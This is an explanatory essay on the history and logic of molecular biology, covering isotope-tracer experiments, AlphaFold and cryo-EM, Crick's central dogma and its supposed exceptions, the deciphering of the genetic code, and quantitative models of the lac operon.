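Isotopes are versions of an element whose atoms differ in mass, and some are radioactive. Isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so biologists can use them to follow a substance through a living cell. Hershey and Chase (1952) used them in *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage* to find out which part of a phage enters a bacterium. Phage protein contains sulphur and almost no phosphorus, while DNA contains phosphorus and no sulphur, so they labelled the protein of some phages with radioactive sulphur and the DNA of others with radioactive phosphorus.

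Hershey and Chase let the phages attach to bacteria and then shook the mixture in a kitchen blender to tear off whatever remained outside. This removed 75% of the sulphur, which was in the phages' protein, but only 15% of the phosphorus, which was in their DNA. The bacteria could still produce new phages, and these contained less than 1% of the original sulphur but at least 30% of the original phosphorus. Evidently most of the DNA had entered the bacteria and most of the protein had not.

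The experiment did not prove that genes consist of DNA alone. A quarter of the sulphur remained with the bacteria, and some other substance without sulphur could have entered along with the DNA. Hershey and Chase concluded only that DNA has "some function" in the growth of phages and warned against drawing further chemical conclusions. Olby thinks the tracers would not have convinced people without pictures from electron microscopes, which also came from physics.

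A second experiment tested how DNA copies itself. Meselson and Stahl (1958), in *The Replication of DNA in Escherichia coli*, grew bacteria for 14 generations on a heavy isotope of nitrogen, then switched them to ordinary nitrogen. All the DNA was heavy at the start, and any new DNA would be light. The main ideas about copying made different predictions:

| How DNA copies itself | After one generation | After two generations |
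|---|---|---|
| Each old strand pairs with a new one | All half-heavy | Half half-heavy, half light |
| The old molecule stays whole | Half heavy, half light | One quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| Every strand mixes old and new pieces | All half-heavy | All one-quarter heavy |

These molecules were hard to tell apart because heavy DNA is less than 1% denser than light DNA. Meselson and Stahl, with Jerome Vinograd, developed a method of separating them by spinning DNA in a solution of caesium chloride at almost 45,000 revolutions per minute for 20 hours. The spinning concentrated the salt towards the outside, so the solution became denser with distance from the centre. Each kind of DNA collected in a band where the solution's density matched its own.

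After one generation, the DNA formed a single band midway between the positions of heavy and light DNA. After two there were equal amounts of half-heavy and light DNA, as Watson and Crick's proposal predicted. Heating the half-heavy molecules split them into one heavy and one light part, each about half the original weight. Delbrück's scheme of breaking and rejoining would have put old and new pieces into both parts.

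Meselson and Stahl noted that they had not shown that the two parts were single strands. Salmon DNA, unlike bacterial DNA, did not halve in weight when they heated it, which left open the possibility that bacterial DNA had a more complicated structure than Watson and Crick proposed. Later research confirmed that the parts were single strands. The experiment needed the ultracentrifuge, but Meselson and Stahl already had a precise question and adapted the instrument to answer it.

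### Sequencing, cryo-electron microscopy and AlphaFold

Radioactive labels also helped Frederick Sanger read the order of bases in DNA in the 1970s. Later machines used fluorescent dyes, lasers and cameras, and the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022.

Cryo-electron microscopy removed the need for crystals. Researchers freeze a thin layer of solution so quickly that ice crystals cannot form, image many thousands of individual molecules with an electron beam, and combine the images by computer. Magnetic lenses can focus electrons into an image, which preserves the phases that X-ray photographs lose. Much better detectors became available in the early 2010s, and in 2020 two groups used the method to distinguish single atoms in a protein.

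Critics often object that research led by instruments produces only catalogues without a good question. The Protein Structure Initiative, which the US National Institutes of Health funded from 2000 to 2015, is an example. Its laboratories solved thousands of protein structures at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The laboratories chose many proteins because these seemed unlike any with a known structure, not because biologists had asked how they worked, and critics complained that biologists learned little from the results.

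The Protein Data Bank, a public archive that has collected structures since 1971, is a contrasting case. It now holds more than 200,000 structures, including those from the initiative. Most of the researchers who deposited them were studying particular proteins, but the collection became the training data for AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence of amino acids.

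AlphaFold also uses cheap sequencing. It compares a protein with related ones from other species and looks for positions that tend to change together. Such positions are probably close together in the folded protein, because when two amino acids touch, a mutation in one may do less harm if the other changes to match. In a 2020 competition, entrants predicted structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's typical error for the main chain was about 1 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best entrant. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

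AlphaFold therefore passes the test of quantitative prediction for many proteins. It also outputs a confidence score for each amino acid, which gives users some idea of where its predictions fail. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the method to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, reported a newer system that was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting the structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, but the company kept the method secret.

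None of these systems provides a theory of folding. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. Many proteins fold in less than a second, so they cannot pass through every shape, and AlphaFold's final structure does not show the route they take. In 2022 Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane compared the intermediate steps of AlphaFold 2 and other predictors with folding experiments. The predictors identified folding pathways less well than a simple rule based on features such as chain length.

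In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether AlphaFold 3 and similar systems had learned the physics of how molecules bind. They changed the amino acids in a protein's binding site so that its usual partner should no longer bind there. The systems often still put the partner in the same place, which suggests that they relied partly on memorized patterns.

AlphaFold also usually predicts one shape, or a few similar ones, whereas haemoglobin and many other proteins work by changing shape. BioEmu, a neural network Microsoft published in 2025, generates a range of shapes for a protein and estimates how common each one is. Its developers trained it partly on physical simulations of moving proteins, because the Protein Data Bank consists mainly of still structures.

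## The central dogma and the genetic code

By 1957 X-ray photographs had helped to reveal the structure of DNA, but nobody knew how a sequence of bases could specify a protein. Francis Crick lectured on the problem in London that September. In the published version, *On Protein Synthesis*, he called the evidence that DNA and RNA control the making of proteins "rather meagre". To make the problem manageable, he assumed that a protein folds by itself once its amino acids are in the right order, which left only the order to explain. He also assumed that all organisms build their proteins from the same 20 amino acids, and that the unusual ones in some proteins are standard ones that the cell has altered.

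Crick then proposed two principles. According to the sequence hypothesis, the order of bases in a nucleic acid (DNA or RNA) determines the order of amino acids in a protein. According to the central dogma, once this information has got into a protein, it cannot get out again. "Information" here means only the exact order of the bases or amino acids. The name "central dogma" was unfortunate, because Crick thought a dogma was a bold idea with little direct evidence. He later called the central dogma a "basic assumption".

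### Nine possible transfers

There are nine possible ways to transfer a sequence among DNA, RNA and protein, including transfers between molecules of the same kind. In *Central Dogma of Molecular Biology*, Crick (1970) sorted them into three groups. General transfers can occur in all cells, special transfers occur only in special circumstances, and unknown transfers are those the central dogma rules out.

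| Transfer | Crick's class in 1970 | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| DNA → DNA | General | Cells copying their genes |
| DNA → RNA | General | Transcription |
| RNA → protein | General | Translation |
| RNA → RNA | Special | Many viruses |
| RNA → DNA | Special | Some viruses, and many cells |
| DNA → protein | Special | Only in artificial mixtures outside cells |
| Protein → protein | Unknown | Never seen |
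| Protein → RNA | Unknown | Never seen |
| Protein → DNA | Unknown | Never seen, though one recent case is close |

Crick ruled out the last three for chemical reasons. DNA and RNA have similar bases, which pair with each other, so either can serve as a template for the other. Amino acids have quite different structures, and cells need very complex machinery to translate a sequence of bases into a sequence of amino acids. Crick thought this machinery was unlikely to run backwards, so a cell would need separate machinery for reverse translation, and nobody had found any trace of it.

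James Watson's 1965 textbook gave the central dogma as DNA → RNA → protein, and many students now learn it as "DNA makes RNA makes protein". Cobb (2017), in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*, points out that Crick meant something very different. Crick's version only rules out certain routes, while Watson's describes the usual route and so makes any other an exception. According to Asimov Press' *Francis Crick Was Misunderstood*, Crick heard in 2003 that the biologist Phillip Sharp was planning a talk on exceptions to the central dogma, and wrote to suggest that he call it "Watson's Dogma" instead.

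### The supposed exceptions

In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore separately discovered reverse transcriptase, a viral enzyme that makes DNA from an RNA template. *Nature* published an editorial called "Central dogma reversed", and Crick wrote his 1970 paper in response. Reverse transcription contradicts Watson's version of the dogma but not Crick's, since Crick had marked RNA → DNA as possible in his 1956 notes. He underestimated how common reverse transcription is, though. Human cells use an RNA template to extend the ends of their chromosomes, and at least a third of the human genome consists of sequences that reverse transcription inserted.

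The viruses that cause polio and influenza copy RNA into RNA without using DNA. This also contradicts only Watson's version of the dogma. Biologists already knew of RNA viruses in the 1950s, and Crick had allowed for them from the start.

Prions, the misfolded proteins that cause scrapie in sheep and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in people, were a more serious challenge because they appear to multiply. Crick mentioned scrapie in 1970 as a possible problem for his scheme, since nobody then knew what the infectious agent was. Researchers later found that a prion makes normal copies of the same protein misfold as it has. The amino acid sequence still comes from the host's gene, and mice without that gene do not get scrapie. Prions therefore pass on a shape but not a sequence. They do not fit Watson's version, which has no arrow from protein to protein, but they are consistent with Crick's. Crick's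 rule survives because he defined information narrowly, but he chose that definition decades before anyone understood prions, and it makes clear what would count as an exception.

In RNA editing, a cell changes the bases of an RNA copy before translating it. The human gene for apolipoprotein B, a protein that carries fat in the blood, produces a protein of 4,536 amino acids in the liver. In the intestine, an enzyme changes one C in the RNA to U, the base that RNA has in place of T. This creates a stop signal that ends the protein after 2,152 amino acids. Editing is an exception to the simplest reading of Watson's version, in which the DNA sequence alone determines the protein. It is consistent with Crick's version, because the enzyme alters one base and does not copy its own sequence into the RNA.

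Cells also attach small chemical groups to DNA, which can switch genes off, and offspring sometimes inherit these marks. In animals the marks usually disappear within a few generations, though some last much longer in plants. They don't change the order of the bases, so they contradict neither version of the central dogma, but they are evidence against the separate idea that organisms inherit only DNA sequences.

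### A protein that specifies a DNA sequence

Since 2024 researchers have found more serious candidates for exceptions to the central dogma among the enzymes that bacteria use against phages. The defence system DRT2 repeatedly copies a short piece of RNA into a long strand of DNA. The repeats form a gene that was not in the bacterium's genome, and the protein it encodes stops the infected cell from growing. The gene's sequence still comes from RNA, however, which the central dogma allows.

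DRT3, another defence system, is harder to classify. Two papers describe how it works: *Protein-templated synthesis of dinucleotide repeat DNA by an antiphage reverse transcriptase* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *Coordinated RNA- and protein-templated synthesis of double-stranded DNA* (Wang, Yoneyama and colleagues, 2026). The system contains two enzymes that each make one strand of DNA. DRT3a copies a piece of RNA in the ordinary way, producing a repeating TGTGTG sequence. DRT3b makes the matching strand, CACACA, without any DNA or RNA to copy. The two strands then pair up.

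Wang and colleagues used cryo-electron microscopy to find out what determines which base DRT3b adds. Two of its amino acids, a glutamate and an arginine, sit next to the place where the enzyme adds each new base. When the last base is a C, the arginine bonds to it and the glutamate favours an A. When the last base is an A, there is no room for the arginine, which moves forward and favours a C. The purified enzyme produced the same repeating sequence even when all four bases were available.

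Samuel Sternberg, who led one of the groups, says in Starr's (2026) *Scientists Discover a Bizarre New Way Life Can Make DNA... Without DNA* that "in a very literal sense" the enzyme DRT3b translates information from its amino acid sequence into DNA. Alex Gao, who led the other group, disagrees that this challenges the central dogma. He told Shaastra's *DNA shows a new way* that DRT3b is not a general route from amino acids to DNA. Niazi (2026), in *Protein-directed nucleotide selection in the DRT3 defense system*, also argues that Crick's rule still holds, because the enzyme's shape determines the DNA sequence, much as the shape of some other enzymes determines where they cut DNA. The enzyme does not read a protein one amino acid at a time.

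The mutation experiments support Gao and Niazi. If DRT3b had a code, replacing one of the two important amino acids should have produced a different DNA sequence. When Wang and colleagues replaced them, the enzyme usually stopped making DNA, and one milder substitution left it making some of the usual sequence. DRT3b contains 667 amino acids, but the DNA it makes just repeats two letters. Biologists have also long known of enzymes that add the bases CCA to the end of certain RNA molecules without a template.

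Even so, DRT3 is closer to a transfer from protein to DNA than anything biologists had seen before, and it may not be unique. *Antiviral reverse transcriptase–primase synthesizes protein-templated DNA* reports that DRT7, a related system, uses a protein template to make long runs of T. An enzyme that produced different DNA when given different proteins would be a true exception to the central dogma.

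Crick thought that finding a real exception to the central dogma in a living cell would "shake the whole intellectual basis of molecular biology". Matthew Cobb, writing for Asimov Press, thinks the field would survive, because the dogma only describes the transfers of information that organisms happen to use. He suggests that reverse translation would be of little use to them. A microbe that sometimes needs a different enzyme can keep genes for both and switch between them, which is faster and safer than rewriting its DNA.

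### Two elegant codes

The sequence hypothesis implied that a code existed but did not specify it. George Gamow, a Russian-born physicist best known for his work on the Big Bang, made the first detailed proposal. He wrote to Watson and Crick in 1953, soon after they published the double helix. Crick (1963) recalled that the letter prompted him and Watson to draw up the list of 20 amino acids. Gamow also founded the RNA Tie Club, a group of 20 scientists, one for each amino acid, who exchanged ideas about the code.

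DNA has four bases. Single bases could specify four amino acids and pairs could specify 16, so a code for 20 needs groups of at least three bases. But there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triplets. Gamow and others tried to explain why 64 triplets should specify exactly 20 amino acids.

In the scheme Gamow published in 1954, proteins formed directly on DNA. He noticed diamond-shaped hollows along the double helix, with a base at each corner, and suggested that each kind of hollow fitted one amino acid. Two opposite corners held a base pair, either A with T or G with C, which gave two possibilities if left and right did not matter. The other two corners could hold any bases, which gave ten combinations if order did not matter, four with the same base twice and six with different bases. There were therefore 2 × 10 = 20 different hollows.

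The scheme was ingenious but wrong. Cells can make proteins outside the nucleus, away from most of their DNA. Neighbouring hollows also shared bases, so only four bases determined each pair of neighbouring amino acids. Four bases have 256 possible sequences, whereas 20 amino acids can form 400 ordered pairs, so many pairs should never have occurred. As chemists worked out more protein sequences, they found no such restrictions. In 1957 Sydney Brenner used the known sequences to rule out every code in which each triplet overlaps the next by two bases. Vernon Ingram also found that the sickle-cell anaemia mutation apparently changes just one amino acid in haemoglobin, whereas a changed base in an overlapping code would often alter two or three in a row.

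If triplets do not overlap, something has to determine where each one begins. The sequence GACCUGCUA can be read as GAC, CUG, CUA, but starting one base later gives ACC and UGC. *Comma-less Codes* (Crick, Griffith and Orgel, 1956), a note for the RNA Tie Club that was published in a journal the following year, proposed that only some triplets stand for amino acids and the rest are nonsense. If every triplet read from a wrong starting point is nonsense, the message has only one possible reading and needs no commas between triplets.

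This requirement limits the number of meaningful triplets. AAA cannot be one of them, because two in a row would give AAAAAA, in which AAA also appears in the wrong positions. The same applies to CCC, GGG and UUU, which leaves 60. These fall into groups of three, such as ABC, BCA and CAB, where each letter stands for any base and the members differ only in where one starts reading. If ABC is meaningful, ABCABC can occur, and it contains BCA and CAB in the wrong positions. Only one triplet from each group can therefore be meaningful, so the maximum is

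(64 − 4) / 3 = 20

Crick and his colleagues also showed that a code with 20 triplets was possible. If the bases are numbered from 1 to 4, one such code consists of the 20 triplets *xyz* in which *x* is less than *y* and *z* is no greater than *y*. When two of these triplets are side by side, as *xyz* and *x′y′z′*, the misplaced triplet *yzx′* is nonsense because *y* is not less than *z*, and *zx′y′* is nonsense because *y′* is greater than *x′*.

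Gamow's code and the comma-free code both gave exactly 20 amino acids, but they could not both be right. Their inventors already knew the number they had to match, and matching one number is weak evidence when theorists can try many schemes. Crick and colleagues were cautious about the comma-free code. They opened their note with a quotation from Francis Bacon saying that the subtlety of nature exceeds that of argument, and ended it with "in any case it makes a nice problem".

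Crick had more success when he reasoned from chemistry. In 1955 he argued that nucleic acids could not provide hollows shaped to hold different amino acids. He suggested instead that small adaptor molecules, probably containing a few bases, attach to the amino acids and pair with the RNA. Mahlon Hoagland and Paul Zamecnik were already preparing to publish their discovery of such molecules, now called transfer RNA, when Crick gave his 1957 lecture.

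### How experiments solved the code

Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, biochemists at the US National Institutes of Health, did not belong to the RNA Tie Club. In 1961 they broke open *E. coli* cells and used the contents to make proteins in a test tube. They added artificial RNA containing only the base U and tested which radioactive amino acids ended up in the protein. The result was a chain made only of the amino acid phenylalanine.

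If the code uses triplets, UUU must stand for phenylalanine. The experiment therefore refuted the comma-free code, in which UUU had to be nonsense. Researchers could also use the method to work out the rest of the genetic code by supplying different artificial RNAs and identifying the resulting proteins.

Nirenberg and Matthaei had not shown that the code uses triplets. Evidence for that came later in 1961 from Crick, Leslie Barnett, Brenner and Richard Watts-Tobin. They treated phages with a chemical that tends to insert or delete a single base, and studied the effects on one gene. A sentence of three-letter words shows what they expected to happen:

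| Change | How the sentence reads |
|---|---|
| None | THE BIG DOG ATE THE HAM |
| One letter added | THE XBI GDO GAT ETH EHA M |
| One added, one removed | THE XBI GDO ATE THE HAM |
| Three added | THE XBI GXD OGX ATE THE HAM |

One or two insertions usually destroyed the gene's function. Three insertions close together often restored it, as did an insertion followed closely by a deletion. One would expect this if the cell reads the gene three bases at a time from a fixed starting point. The experiment could not rule out that the cell reads some larger multiple of three, because nobody had directly counted the inserted bases.

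These results were also evidence against the comma-free code. Between an insertion and a deletion, the machinery reads every triplet in the wrong position. In a comma-free code all of those triplets would be nonsense, and the gene could not have regained its function. Reading from a fixed starting point determines where each triplet begins without commas or special triplets. Crick, Griffith and Orgel had mentioned this possibility in 1956, but developed the comma-free code instead because there was no evidence either way.

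The remaining work took about five years. In 1964 Nirenberg and Philip Leder found a way to test single triplets by seeing which transfer RNA each one bound. Har Gobind Khorana's group made RNA with known repeating sequences. UCUCUC, for example, contains UCU and CUC in turn, and it produced a protein in which serine and leucine alternated. By 1966 researchers had a complete table of the 64 triplets, of which 61 stand for amino acids and three mark the end of a protein.

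| Triplets for each amino acid | Number of amino acids | Total triplets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The codon table has some order, since triplets for the same amino acid often differ only in the third base. But no simple formula explains why there are 20 amino acids, and Crick later suggested that much of the code might be a frozen accident of evolution. Researchers could only learn which triplet codes for which amino acid by experiment, although theorists had assumed that the code would be mathematically elegant.

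### What the code predicts

The genetic code does well on all three tests of a principled science. It is general, because almost all organisms use the same table, with a few small variations. It also makes exact predictions. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, and anyone who knows the sequence of the finished messenger RNA and where translation starts can usually predict which one the cell will make.

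The code also lets biologists control which proteins a cell makes. In 1978 researchers in California designed DNA for human insulin from its known amino acid sequence, choosing one triplet for each amino acid. They built the DNA chemically and put it into *E. coli*, which produced the insulin chains. This design step was a reverse translation, which no known cell performs, although nothing in the code prevents it. In 2002 Crick himself suggested that evolution could have produced a similar backwards mechanism.

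Predicting a protein from the original gene is harder. In humans and many other organisms, cells cut sections out of the RNA copy of a gene before translating it, and may join the remaining sections in different combinations. One gene can therefore produce several proteins, and the table of triplets does not show which of them a cell will make.

Knowing the code is also not enough to work out what a protein does. In sickle-cell anaemia, a change from GAG to GUG in the messenger RNA replaces glutamic acid with valine in haemoglobin, as the table predicts. But researchers had to study the protein itself to learn why this makes people ill. They found that the altered molecules stick together in long fibres when they give up their oxygen, which bends red blood cells out of shape.

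The central dogma and the code also leave out when a cell uses a gene and how much protein it makes. Crick said explicitly that his rule did not cover control or the rates of these processes. *E. coli* has the same gene for an enzyme that digests the sugar lactose whether or not lactose is present, but it makes much more of the enzyme when it needs it.

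## The lac operon as a fully worked mechanism

*E. coli* grows fastest on glucose. When glucose runs out it can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, but it needs two proteins that it otherwise hardly makes. The enzyme β-galactosidase splits lactose into simpler sugars, and a permease carries lactose into the cell. The genes for these proteins lie next to each other on the bacterium's DNA, along with a third gene that the cell does not need for growth on lactose. The cell copies all three into one messenger RNA. Biologists call a group of genes controlled together like this an operon, and this one is the lac operon. It was the first case in which they worked out how a cell turns genes on and off.

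RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, starts by binding a stretch of DNA called the promoter. A protein called the lac repressor can bind the operator, a short sequence next to the promoter, and while the repressor is bound, the polymerase cannot start copying. When lactose enters the cell, β-galactosidase converts a little of it into a similar sugar, allolactose. Allolactose is the inducer: it binds the repressor and changes its shape, so that the repressor releases the operator.

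The promoter is weak, so removing the repressor is not enough for high expression. A second protein, the activator CRP, helps the polymerase bind. CRP works only when bound to cyclic AMP, a small molecule whose level rises when glucose is scarce. Glucose also keeps lactose out of the cell by blocking the permease.

| Lactose | Glucose | Repressor on the operator | Activator on the DNA | Expression |
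|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Present | Yes | No | Almost none |
| Absent | Absent | Yes | Yes | Very low |
| Present | Present | Part of the time | No | Low |
| Present | Absent | Rarely | Yes | High |

Expression never falls to zero, because the repressor occasionally drops off the DNA. The cell therefore always has a few molecules of permease, which let in the first lactose, and of β-galactosidase, which turn some of it into inducer.

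### From growth curves to the operon

Jacques Monod came across the problem in Paris in 1940, while measuring how fast bacteria grow on pairs of sugars. They grew steadily on some pairs, but on others they used up one sugar, stopped growing completely, and resumed once they could use the other. A colleague, André Lwoff, suggested that this might involve "enzyme adaptation", a phenomenon known since about 1900, in which microbes acquire an enzyme when they meet the substance it acts on. In his Nobel lecture, *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions*, Monod (1965) recalled that he had never heard of it.

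Mishra writes in *The Genetic Control and Cytoplasmic Expression of 'Inducibility'* that many scientists thought the sugar moulded an existing protein into the right shape. Monod and his colleagues used isotopes to show that the bacteria build β-galactosidase from scratch. They also compared many chemical relatives of lactose. Some were powerful inducers even though the enzyme could not break them down, while one that it broke down very well did not induce at all. The inducer therefore had to act on some part of the cell other than the enzyme.

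Mutants gave a clue to what that part was. Some bacteria made β-galactosidase and the other two proteins all the time, with or without an inducer, although each protein has its own gene. The mutation was in a fourth gene, called *i*. Monod first suspected that the mutants produced an inducer of their own. The alternative was that normal bacteria produce an inhibitor and the mutants had lost it. A cell with both a normal and a mutant copy of the gene should make the enzyme constantly if the mutant copy produces an inducer, but only when an inducer is added if the normal copy produces an inhibitor.

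Bacteria usually have a single copy of each gene, but some can inject DNA into others, a process called conjugation. Arthur Pardee, François Jacob and Monod used this in an experiment published in 1959. Their donors had a normal *i* gene and a normal gene for β-galactosidase, called *z*. The recipients had defective versions of both. Without an inducer, neither strain could make the enzyme, because the donors' *z* gene was off and the recipients' did not work. The donors were sensitive to the antibiotic streptomycin and to a phage, while the recipients were resistant to both, so the experimenters could ensure that any enzyme came from the recipients (Memorial University, *PAJAMO Experiment*).

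The recipients began making β-galactosidase at the full rate almost as soon as the *z* gene arrived. They stopped after about an hour unless the experimenters added an inducer. This fitted the idea of an inhibitor. The recipients contained none at first, so the new *z* gene could work until the new *i* gene had produced enough to shut it off. In the reverse cross, mutant donors injected their DNA into normal recipients, which made no enzyme without an inducer. These recipients had the same combination of genes, but they already contained the inhibitor.

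Monod and a colleague had half-jokingly discussed the idea that the inducer works by inhibiting an inhibitor, which they called the "theory of double bluff". Monod took it seriously only after the physicist Leo Szilard proposed the same idea at a seminar in Paris.

The speed of the response also led to the discovery of messenger RNA. Biologists then believed that each gene produced its own stable ribosomes, the structures on which cells assemble proteins. A gene that had to build ribosomes first could hardly work at full rate within minutes. *Genetics of the bacterial cell* (Jacob, 1965) describes how Jacob and Monod proposed a short-lived RNA messenger instead. In June 1960 Jacob, Sydney Brenner and Matthew Meselson tested the idea in Max Delbrück's laboratory at Caltech. They found that phage RNA attaches to ribosomes the bacterium had made before infection, so the same ribosomes can make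 different proteins.

If a repressor exists, it must act on something. Jacob compared the repressor to a radio signal that keeps a door shut. Suppose two transmitters send the signal to two doors, each with its own receiver. If one transmitter breaks, both doors stay shut because the other is still sending, but if one receiver breaks, only its door opens. Jacob and Monod built bacteria with two copies of the lac region and looked for both kinds of fault. Some mutations had no effect as long as the cell had one normal copy of the *i* gene, as with a broken transmitter. Others switched on only the genes on the same piece of DNA, as with a broken receiver, and these defined the operator, the site where the repressor acts. Mutations of both kinds changed the output of all three proteins by the same proportion, which suggested that the three genes shared one switch.

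Jacob and Monod published the full model in 1961. They had inferred the repressor from its effects, and nobody had isolated one. It might have been RNA, which could recognise DNA by pairing with it, but by 1965 there was genetic evidence that it was a protein. The following year Walter Gilbert, a former theoretical physicist, and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it. They put bacterial extracts in a bag that small molecules could pass through, and added a radioactive inducer. Slightly more of the inducer collected inside the bag than outside, because something in the extract bound it. Extracts from mutants without a working repressor did not have this effect. Gilbert and Müller-Hill estimated that a cell has only about ten repressor molecules for each copy of the operon, which explains why the repressor had been so hard to find. In 1967 they showed that the purified protein binds DNA containing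 the lac operator and that the inducer makes it detach.

### What the 1961 model left out

Jacob had found that a similar repressor keeps some phages dormant inside bacteria. Because the two examples were so different, he and Monod suspected that all gene regulation worked by repression. They were wrong even about the lac operon. In the late 1960s geneticists found mutants in which the operon stayed nearly silent for reasons unrelated to the repressor. Schwartz and Beckwith, in *Mutants Missing a Factor Necessary for the Expression of Catabolite-Sensitive Operons*, describe the effect of glucose as a second kind of control, separate from the repressor. The factor these mutants lacked turned out to be part of the CRP system.

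The model also treated a culture of bacteria as if every cell behaved like the average. In *Induced synthesis of enzymes in bacteria analyzed at the cellular level* (1953), Seymour Benzer of the phage group used phages to break open bacteria and measure how β-galactosidase was distributed among them. He found that all the cells made the enzyme at the same rate under some conditions but at very different rates under others. Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner explained the difference in 1957. When they supplied a little of an artificial inducer, some cells made the enzyme at the full rate and others made practically none, and the descendants of each cell stayed in the same state for many generations. The cells diverge because one that happens to make some permease takes in more inducer, which leads it to make still more permease.

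Ertugrul Ozbudak and colleagues measured the operon's switching in 2004 with a fluorescent protein. Cells that started "off" needed more than about 30 micromolar of an artificial inducer to switch on, while cells that started "on" stayed on until the concentration fell below about 3 micromolar. Between these limits, a cell's behaviour depended on its history as well as its genes and surroundings. The researchers did not see the same effect with lactose itself, which the cell breaks down.

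The operon also has three operators, but the model included only one. A repressor molecule has four identical protein chains that form two DNA-binding heads, so it can bind two operators at once and loop the DNA between them. When Stefan Oehler, Müller-Hill and colleagues removed the two extra operators in 1990, repression fell from about 1,300-fold to about 18-fold, although the strongest operator remained.

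Textbooks often describe the operon as a logical AND gate, on only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. Yaakov Setty and colleagues tested this in 2003 by measuring the promoter's activity at about a hundred combinations of cyclic AMP and an artificial inducer. They found four levels of activity instead of two. Their model implied that a few mutations could turn the promoter into a much purer logic gate. *Plasticity of the cis-Regulatory Input Function of a Gene* (Mayo, Setty and colleagues, 2006) reports measurements of 12 variants with mutations where the two regulatory proteins bind. Some behaved like AND gates, some like OR gates, and some responded to only one of the two signals.

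### A formula for repression

The biophysicist Rob Phillips and his colleagues at Caltech wanted to predict how strongly a gene is expressed, not only whether it is on. They started with Oehler and Müller-Hill's simplified version of the lac operon, which has one operator and no loops, and they also left out the permease. *Figure 1 Theory Meets Figure 2 Experiments* (Phillips, Belliveau and colleagues, 2018) calls this arrangement the "hydrogen atom" of gene regulation, after the simple system on which physicists tested quantum theory.

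They predict the fold-change, which is a gene's expression with the repressor present divided by its expression without it. A fold-change of 0.1 means that the repressor cuts expression to a tenth. They assume that the cell makes RNA at a rate proportional to the fraction of time that polymerase spends on the promoter.

The promoter can be empty, occupied by polymerase or blocked by a repressor. Give the empty state a weight of 1, and let *p* and *r* be the weights of the other two, meaning how much time the promoter spends in each compared with the time it is empty. The fraction of time with polymerase bound is then *p*/(1 + *p* + *r*). Without any repressor it is *p*/(1 + *p*). Dividing the first by the second gives

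fold-change = (1 + p) / (1 + p + r)

At a weak promoter *p* is only about 0.01, so the fold-change is close to 1/(1 + *r*), which does not depend on the properties of the polymerase.

To find *r*, suppose that the cell has R repressors and therefore 2R heads. These are nearly always attached to DNA somewhere, usually at sites where they have no effect. There are about as many such sites as there are base pairs in the genome, N. If the operator were no more attractive than any other site, the chance of finding a head there would be about 2R/N. But a head on the operator has a lower energy than one elsewhere. Call the difference E, which is negative. By the same law of statistical physics that Delbrück used to estimate the stability of genes, this multiplies the weight by e^(−E/kT), where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. The result is

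fold-change = 1 / (1 + (2R/N) e^(−E/kT))

Take 10 repressors, a genome of 5 million base pairs and an energy of −15.3 kT, the value for the strongest natural operator. Then 2R/N is 4 millionths and e^15.3 is about 4.4 million. Their product is about 17.6, so the fold-change is 1/18.6, or roughly 0.05. This is very close to the 18-fold repression that Oehler measured with one operator. The same calculation for the two weaker operators, and for ten times as many repressors, gives:

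| Operator | Energy E | Fold-change with 10 repressors | Fold-change with 100 repressors |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | −15.3 kT | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| O2 | −13.9 kT | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| O3 | −9.7 kT | 0.94 | 0.60 |

To test the formula, Garcia and Phillips (2011), in *Quantitative dissection of the simple repression input–output function*, measured expression in strains with different amounts of repressor, used the formula to calculate how many repressors each strain must contain, and then counted the repressors independently with antibodies. The number of repressors varied about a hundredfold between strains, and the fold-change varied by a factor of nearly 10,000. They needed only one strain to find the energy for each operator, and could then use that value to make predictions for the other strains. Later experiments added decoy operators elsewhere in the cell to draw repressors away from the gene,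 and the theory predicted their effect too.

The next step was to include the inducer. Razo-Mejia, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Tuning transcriptional regulation through signaling*, assume that each repressor flips between an active shape, which binds the operator tightly, and an inactive one. The inducer binds the inactive shape far more strongly and so holds the repressor in it. If *c* is the concentration of inducer, the active fraction of repressors is

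A = (1 + c/K₁)² / [(1 + c/K₁)² + e^(−D/kT) (1 + c/K₂)²]

Here D is the energy difference between the two shapes, 4.5 kT, and K₁ and K₂ measure how weakly the inducer binds the active and inactive shapes. The squares appear because each half of a repressor has two binding sites for the inducer. Replacing R with R × A in the earlier formula gives the fold-change. With no inducer, about 99% of repressors are active. With a large excess of inducer, only about 0.1% are active, which would restore expression in the example above to about 98% of its unrepressed level.

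Razo-Mejia and colleagues built 18 strains by combining six amounts of repressor with three operators. They estimated K₁ and K₂ from one strain and predicted the responses of the other 17 before measuring them. The predictions agreed very well with the measurements for most strains. They were somewhat inaccurate for the strains with the most repressor, and for the weakest operator the calculated curve had the wrong steepness even after the researchers adjusted the other values to fit. The researchers could have fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to any one strain equally well, but they could not have used it to predict how the other strains would respond.

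This is quantitative prediction of new cases, but it has known limits. If the promoter is strong, *p* no longer drops out. *Broccoli aptamer allows quantitative transcription regulation studies in vitro* describes a test-tube experiment with a strong promoter, in which the fold-change depended on the polymerase as well as the repressor. The energy E also has to be measured because, according to Phillips and colleagues, researchers generally cannot calculate it from the structures of the repressor and the DNA.

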